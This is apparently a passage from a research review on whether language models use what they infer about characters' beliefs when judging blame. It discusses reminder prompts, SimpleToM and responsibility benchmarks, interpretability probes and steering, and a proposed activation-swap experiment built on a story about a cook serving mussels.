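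Chung and colleagues separated some of these effects for predictions of behaviour. They tested Jev, a "typed decision model", which chooses among listed options and gives each a probability instead of writing text. On 200 SimpleToM stories, it scored as follows:

| Text added before the behaviour question | Correct |
|---|---|
| None | 65.0% |
| Awareness question without an answer | 80.5% |
| Awareness question with Jev's own answer | 88.5% |
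| Awareness question with the opposite answer | 75.5% |

About two-thirds of the improvement came from the question alone. The content of the answer also mattered, since Jev scored 13 points higher with its own answer than with the opposite one. But even with the opposite answer, which was usually wrong, Jev scored higher than with no reminder.

Chung and colleagues then made the added answer always "No". Jev made the same 200 choices as it had with its own answers, although 9% of its own answers had been "Yes". So this experiment gives no evidence that Jev benefited from having its own answer for each story. They ran the same test on BigToM, a benchmark that includes characters with true beliefs as well as false ones. Jev scored 98.0% with the question alone, 97.5% with its own answer and 97.0% with the opposite answer. Scores this high left little room for the answer to help, but the opposite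 answer could have lowered the score much more than it did. The prompt warned that the earlier answer might be incorrect, which may have led Jev to disregard it.

Nobody seems to have published this control for moral verdicts. It would be easy to run on the story of Mara, the cook, in the version where she checks the mussels carefully, thinks they are good, and Tomas falls ill. Here are invented blame ratings, from 1 to 7, for three models:

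| Text before the blame question | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| "Did Mara think the mussels would make Tomas ill?" | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| The same question, answered "No" | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| The same question, answered "Yes" | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| "Did Mara think Tomas had ordered soup?", answered "No" | 6 | 6 | 3 |

An ordinary reminder would seem to lower the blame in all three models, but for different reasons. Model A needs the belief stated, while Model B only needs a prompt to consider it. Model C assigns less blame whenever the prompt mentions Mara's thoughts, whatever they are. The opposite answer reveals this, because Model C's blame stays at 3 even when the reminder says that Mara expected the illness. The irrelevant question about soup also lowers Model C's blame, which shows that mentioning her thoughts is enough even when they have no bearing on the harm.

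The opposite answer works best in stories that imply Mara's belief, since a model may reject an answer that contradicts an explicit statement. Because the opposite answer isn't the model's own attribution, it can show that a verdict responds to a belief in the prompt, but not that the model would have used its own answer about Mara's belief without being reminded of it. The tester should also add reminders to the version where Mara thinks some mussels are bad, where they should keep blame high or raise it. If reminders lower blame in both versions, they are making the model more lenient whatever Mara believes.

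### Using reminders in practice

The best-supported method is to combine a reminder with an instruction to reason about what each person knows. With this method, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, all released in 2024, gave correct verdicts on reasonableness over 90% of the time. With a reminder alone, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, with option-text scoring, Qwen 2.5 7B reached about 85%, while Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-oss-20B stayed below chance. A general request to consider mental states is not a useful substitute. A longer list of considerations, such as the intention, foreknowledge, control and obligation in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), would need to be tested separately.

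These results concern people who didn't know about a problem. Anyone using the same prompt to review real decisions would also need verdicts to stay harsh when the person did know, and SimpleToM can't show whether they do. The results also don't establish that reminders improve judgments of blame.

There is little evidence on newer models. Gu and colleagues left reasoning models out of these experiments. Chung and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Luna at low reasoning effort and DeepSeek V4 Flash with reasoning turned off. On SimpleToM, the two models answered 87.2% and 90.2% of awareness questions correctly, respectively, but averaged only 31.0% and 55.4% across behaviour and reasonableness. Neither model received a reminder, and the averages don't show how either model did on verdicts alone.

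The model's belief answer is also worth checking before repeating it to the model. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026) found that showing a model its own earlier answer made it keep that answer, whether right or wrong. When the model could see its wrong answer, a note giving only the correct one fixed 23.3% of the errors, while a note that also explained why fixed 71.4%. So if a model wrongly says that Mara knew the mussels were bad, reminding it of that answer may entrench the mistake. Someone who wants a better verdict should explain what in the story shows that she didn't know, but a researcher testing carry-over should leave the wrong answer uncorrected and see whether the verdict follows it.

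## Looking inside the model for the belief behind the blame

A reminder puts the belief into the prompt, so it can't show whether the model would have used that belief without being reminded. Rewriting the story has a similar weakness, because the new words may affect the verdict directly. With open-weight models, researchers can instead look for the belief in the activations that pass from layer to layer, and change it there without changing the story.

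### Probes, steering and swaps

A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's activations. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 stories, half about people who foresaw the harm they caused and half about people who did not. She runs each story through the model and records the activations at one layer, a list *z* of perhaps several thousand numbers. The probe learns a weight for each number and then estimates

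P(foresaw the harm) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−(*w* · *z* + *b*)))

where *w* · *z* is the weighted sum and *b* is a constant. If the probe classifies new stories well above the 50% expected from guessing, the layer contains information about foresight.

A probe's success doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe reads. A probe could probably also read whether the cook is called Mara or Mark, which should make almost no difference to how much blame the cook gets. The probe may also have learned something that accompanies foresight in the training stories, such as more ominous wording.

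Steering tests whether the information affects the model's answer. The probe's weights *w* define a direction, and adding a positive multiple of it to the activations raises the probe's estimate. The researcher adds this vector, lets the model finish, and checks how much blame the answer assigns. If blame rises more than it does after adding a random vector of the same length, the direction affects blame.

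Activation patching swaps some of a model's activations on one prompt for those from another. Researchers use it in causal mediation analysis to find which parts of a model carry an effect. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) illustrates it with two prompts. In the first, a linguist will see the student, and the model completes "the student will be seen by the ...". The second replaces the linguist with an actor. If activations copied from the first prompt make the model answer "linguist" to the second, they carried the information about who does the seeing. The position where this works shifts from the word "linguist" in early layers to the last word of the prompt in late ones, so a swap can fail just because it is made in the wrong place.

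Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, show that probes can read information from a model that the model doesn't use in its answer. They studied questions with an unstated requirement, such as whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. Many models answer "walk", although the car has to be there. Probes predicted whether such a requirement applied with 94.5% accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0% in GPT-OSS-20B. The researchers then copied in activations from a version of the question that stated the requirement. This multiplied the odds of the right answer over the tempting one by about 600 on average in Qwen3-14B, but left them almost unchanged in GPT-OSS-20B.

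Swapping activations between prompts can also have a large effect that has nothing to do with morality. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) reports that when researchers swapped activations between moral prompts, one early block of the network had the largest effect. But the block's average effect was nearly as large for non-moral norms (0.300, against 0.316 for moral prompts). The block carried the identity of whichever word differed between the prompts, but without the non-moral comparison it would have looked like a centre of moral judgment.

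### Responsibility and blame in 32 models

*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, by Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026), is the most direct attempt to connect a model's internal signals with the blame it assigns. They first built a benchmark of 7,639 questions in English and Chinese. About five in eight questions come from constructed stories about events such as traffic accidents and allergic reactions, and the rest come from conflicts described on Reddit.

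In one story, a general on an artillery exercise lets a platoon leader choose which of two abandoned buildings to hit. The general doesn't know that workers are cleaning inside one of them. The platoon leader does know but orders a strike on that building anyway, injuring the workers. The model rates each person's responsibility and blame separately, as "high", "medium", "low" or "no".

Two social psychologists answered the same questions independently, and Yu and colleagues kept only the 86.8% on which the two psychologists agreed. The answers counted as correct are therefore the shared views of two experts on relatively clear cases.

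Grok-4.3 did best of the 32 models, matching the experts on an average of 58.00% of questions across the two tasks and 60.03% on blame alone. Always choosing the most common answer would score about 41% on responsibility and 31% on blame. A fixed rule given the correct mental states and circumstances scored only 46.9% on blame. Knowing what each person knew and intended is evidently not enough without a good way to turn that into a verdict.

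The researchers also compared four prompts. One asked the model to analyse the person's intention, voluntariness, foreknowledge, controllability and obligation before judging. The results are averaged over all 32 models and both tasks. The rank correlation measures how well the models ordered the people within a story.

| Prompt | Exact matches | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.45% | 0.373 |
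| Reason step by step | 43.13% | 0.397 |
| Give an answer, then review it | 40.33% | 0.337 |
| Analyse the five attributes first | 41.93% | 0.387 |

On average, analysing the attributes helped slightly, but less than ordinary step-by-step reasoning did. This is nearly the reverse of the SimpleToM result, where a prompt to reason about awareness helped much more than general reasoning. One likely reason is that SimpleToM depends on a single fact, what the character knows, while these stories require a model to weigh several. The effect also varied widely between models. Compared with answering directly, analysing the attributes raised Kimi-K2.5's score on blame from 51.1% to 58.5% and lowered GPT-5-nano's from 49.8% to 44.1%.

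Several models did much worse when the person could not have foreseen the harm. GPT-5-mini matched the experts' blame in 59.9% of questions about people with foreknowledge and 35.5% of those about people without it. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53.6% and 29.0%. Grok-4.3's scores were nearly the same for both groups, at 60.9% and 59.1%. The weaker models may blame people too heavily for harm they could not foresee. However, these scores don't show whether the errors were too harsh or too mild, and the two groups of questions differ in other ways.

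### Reading and shifting the five attributes

Yu and colleagues then looked inside five small open-weight models: Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B, Qwen3 8B and DeepSeek-R1-1.5B. For the constructed stories, they trained each probe on seven kinds of event and tested it on an eighth, so that its accuracy couldn't depend on a familiar plot. Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed near 50%, as expected.

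Next they steered the models by adding or subtracting each attribute's direction just before the verdict, after removing the part that overlapped with the other attributes' probes. Adding an attribute should raise responsibility or blame, and subtracting it should lower them. A question counted as a success only if the verdict moved at least one step the expected way, both when adding and when subtracting if both were possible. An attribute passed if clearly more than half of the questions succeeded, compared with the unedited model, a random direction and a direction learned from shuffled labels.

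| Attribute | What it means in the study | How well probes read it | Where steering passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention | Performed the action deliberately | Near 90% in the best three models | All five models, both tasks |
| Obligation | Had a duty to prevent the harm | Near 90% in the best three models | All five models, both tasks |
| Foreknowledge | Knew of the harm or should have foreseen it | Less well, especially in the two smallest models | Both tasks in the Llama models, responsibility only in the Qwen models |
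| Voluntariness | Acted freely, not under pressure or orders | Varied by model | Some layers in all five models |
| Controllability | Was practically able to prevent the harm | Varied by model | A few isolated layers |

Steering worked best 60% of the way through the network, where 33 of the 50 combinations of model, task and attribute passed, compared with six at 20% and nine at the final layer.

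We can learn little about beliefs from the strongest results. Yu and colleagues define intention as performing the action deliberately, whether or not the person meant any harm. Mara, the cook, serves the mussels deliberately in every version of her story, so her intention never changes under this definition. She also has a cook's duty to her guests in every version. Intention and duty, the two attributes that shifted verdicts in all five models, would therefore be the same whether she thought the mussels were fresh or spoiled.

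The foreknowledge label is the closest to belief, but it also covers people who should have foreseen the harm and didn't. A direction learned from these labels could mix knowledge with negligence, which a test of carry-over needs to separate.

One of the two models in which foreknowledge shifted blame gave verdicts that were hardly meaningful. Llama 3.2 1B matched the experts on about 16% of blame questions, below the 25% expected from random choice among four answers, and its ordering of the people in each story was almost unrelated to theirs (a correlation of 0.009). Shifting these verdicts shows that the direction influences which word the model chooses, but not that the model has a working judgment of blame that foreknowledge could influence. The evidence on foreknowledge and blame therefore comes mostly from Llama 3.1 8B, which matched the experts 33% of the time.

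The failures are also weak evidence. To pass the test, steering foreknowledge had to shift blame in more than half of the questions, so in the Qwen models it could have done so in 40% and still failed. The researchers also made the edit after the model had written out its reasoning, which may already have settled what each person knew. When they instead edited the last word of the prompt, before any reasoning, some effects remained, particularly in the Llama models, but they were uneven.

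### Directions that carry more than their name

When researchers add a "foreknowledge" direction to a model's activations and it assigns more blame, the direction may represent something broader, such as how serious the event is or how bad the person seems. Removing the direction's overlap with four other attributes helps, but severity is not one of the four. Comparing it with random directions doesn't rule out a broader meaning either, because random directions don't represent any particular attribute.

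Wu and Shi found a spillover of this kind in Gemma 4 12B, using the story of Dr Bauer, a physician who learns of a colleague's fraud. They steered the model towards hostility until its average hostility rating matched people's, an increase of 0.70 points on the 6-point scale. Bauer's self-interest rating rose more, by 0.83 points, and even the rating of his wish to help others rose by 0.25. If the model had also rated his character lower, hostility would have been only one of several possible reasons.

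A researcher can check for such spillover by asking the model other questions after the same edit. If steering foreknowledge makes the model answer that the general knew about the workers, but doesn't change its description of their injuries, the direction probably concerns what he knew. If the model also describes the injuries as worse, severity is a more likely explanation for any rise in blame. Yu and colleagues report how steering changes responsibility and blame, but not how it changes the model's answer about what the person knew.

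Wu and Shi also compared what their probes read with how the model rated each motive at the same moment. They put both on a common scale, where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright and 0 the level for texts that state its opposite. These are the results when Dr Bauer reports the fraud to the authorities:

| Motive | Read from activations | Model's own rating |
|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.66 | 1.26 |
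| Helping others | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Hostility | 0.16 | 0.01 |

Of the four differences, only those for duty and helping others were reliable. So in its written answers the model attributed more virtue to Dr Bauer than the probes found in its activations, though the probes may have missed part of what it represents. This makes it less clear what counts as the model's own attribution. A verdict could follow the internal signal but seem unrelated to the written answer, and a test that records only written answers would miss that link.

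### Where false-belief answers come from

Other researchers have traced how models answer the belief question itself. In an early study, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) used stories such as one in which Noor, a barista, fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. In Mistral 7B, the researchers could read what was really in the pitcher from many attention heads, the components that move information between words. They could read what Noor believed, with over 80% accuracy, from only a small group of heads in the middle layers.

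The researchers steered these heads towards the state they take when Noor believes a false statement. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, while its accuracy on true beliefs fell from 95% to 85%. They then applied the directions found with the belief question while asking what the character would do next. Accuracy for characters with false beliefs rose from 30% to 40%, compared with 31% for random directions. An internal signal found with one question therefore had a modest effect on the answer to another. A test of carry-over to blame would need to show such an effect on moral verdicts, but the second question here was about behaviour.

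The signal may not be specific to minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) compared three kinds of prompt, mainly in Qwen2.5-14B. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves before its owner drives it to Juniper Lane. In the second, someone photographs the truck before it moves. The third is Python code in which a variable either keeps a copy of a list or changes along with it. Each involves a record (a belief, a photograph or a stored value) that may be out of date.

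Sahin and colleagues swapped the output of each of the model's 1,920 attention heads, one at a time, between matched prompts. Heads in layers 29 to 35 mainly responded to whether the record still matched the world, while heads in layers 36 to 46 mainly retrieved the answer, such as "Elm Avenue". Largely the same heads detected the mismatch in all three tasks, and their patterns of effects correlated at 0.76 to 0.87 between tasks. A steering direction learned from photographs shifted the belief answers slightly more than one learned from beliefs. The direction learned from Python code had about three-quarters of the effect.

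So Qwen2.5-14B answers these questions partly with general machinery for noticing that a record is out of date. The researchers point out that this doesn't exclude additional machinery specific to beliefs, and their stories followed only three simple templates. The finding matters for moral judgment because detecting a mismatch isn't enough to assign blame. Mara's belief is false both when she unknowingly serves spoiled mussels and when she serves fresh ones that she thinks are spoiled. She deserves little blame for the accident if she was careful, but a good deal for the attempt. To judge her properly, the model has to work out what she believed, not just that she was wrong.

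### The belief-swap experiment

Each of these studies tested part of the link between belief and blame. All three changed signals inside models, but Zhu and colleagues and Sahin and colleagues then measured the models' answers about belief, while Yu and colleagues measured their moral verdicts. To test the whole link, a researcher would find the signal that controls a model's answer about belief, change it, and check whether the model's answer about blame in the same story also changes.

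Mara's story needs rewriting so that her belief depends on what she sees. Someone swaps the mussels while they are in the kitchen, and Mara either sees the swap or doesn't. She then serves them to Tomas.

| What happens | Mara misses the exchange | Mara sees the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Spoiled mussels replace fresh ones, and Tomas falls ill | Thinks they are fresh (accidental harm) | Thinks they are spoiled (intentional harm) |
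| Fresh mussels replace spoiled ones, and Tomas stays well | Thinks they are spoiled (attempted harm) | Thinks they are fresh (no harm) |

The experiment then has three steps:

1. Ask what Mara thought about the mussels. Copy activations from the version where she sees the exchange into the version where she misses it, and find the smallest set that reverses the answer.
2. In a new run with no belief question, make the same replacement and ask how much blame Mara deserves.
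3. Compare the change in blame with the change produced by rewriting the story so that she really does see the exchange.

If possible, the researcher should replace activations at the words of the story. These models process text from left to right, so the activations there are the same whichever question follows, and the researcher can make the same change before either question. The set of replaced activations has to be small, because replacing all the activations at every word would amount to rewriting the story. If the belief answer changes only when the researcher replaces activations at the last word of the belief question, the model may not infer Mara's belief until someone asks about it, which would help explain why reminders work.

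The two rows of the story also provide a check against general severity. Making the model treat Mara as having seen the exchange should raise blame for the accident and lower it for the attempt. Here are invented blame ratings, from 1 to 7, before and after the replacement:

| What the replacement changes | Accidental harm | Attempted harm |
|---|---|---|
| A belief that the verdict uses | 2 → 6 | 5 → 1 |
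| A belief that the verdict ignores | 6 → 6 | 1 → 1 |
| General severity | 2 → 4 | 5 → 7 |

Real results will probably be less clear-cut, because a replacement may change the belief answer only partly. Suppose that rewriting the accident story raises the probability that Mara knew from 0.05 to 0.95 and blame from 2 to 6, while the replacement raises the probability to 0.77 and blame to 5. The replacement has produced 80% of the full change in belief (0.72 ÷ 0.90) and 75% of the full change in blame (3 ÷ 4), which suggests that the verdict depends heavily on the same signal. If blame had risen only to 2.4, or 10% of the full change, most of the effect of rewriting the story on the verdict would have come through something other than that signal.

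The researcher should also ask the model what was actually in the pot and how ill Tomas became. If those answers change, the replacement has altered more than Mara's belief. Swapping activations between stories that differ in an irrelevant detail she sees, such as a new tablecloth, would show how much such swaps affect blame in general. If replacing the belief doesn't change the verdict, it is worth replacing activations that carry the outcome, to check that changing that part of the model can affect blame at all.

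A search found no published study that had run this experiment on blame. Among the nearest studies, *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) shifts a model's activations along directions for broad moral concerns and measures the effect on its moral judgments. This changes the model's moral response but not its representation of what someone believed. Raimondi and colleagues localised the side-effect effect by replacing a whole layer's activations rather than the belief alone, and they measured only the model's answer about intention.

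Llama 3.1 8B would be a good model to start with. In Saxena and colleagues' tests, it nearly always recognised that SimpleToM's characters were unaware of the problem but usually called their behaviour unreasonable. It is also the best of the models in which steering foreknowledge shifted blame. Since SimpleToM's characters are all unaware, the researcher should first check that the model also recognises when Mara does see the exchange. A larger open-weight model would be a better guide to current systems, because the five that Yu and colleagues examined have between 1 and 8 billion parameters and often judge poorly. Only the developers of closed models such as GPT-5 or Claude, or people they give access to, can run the experiment on those models.
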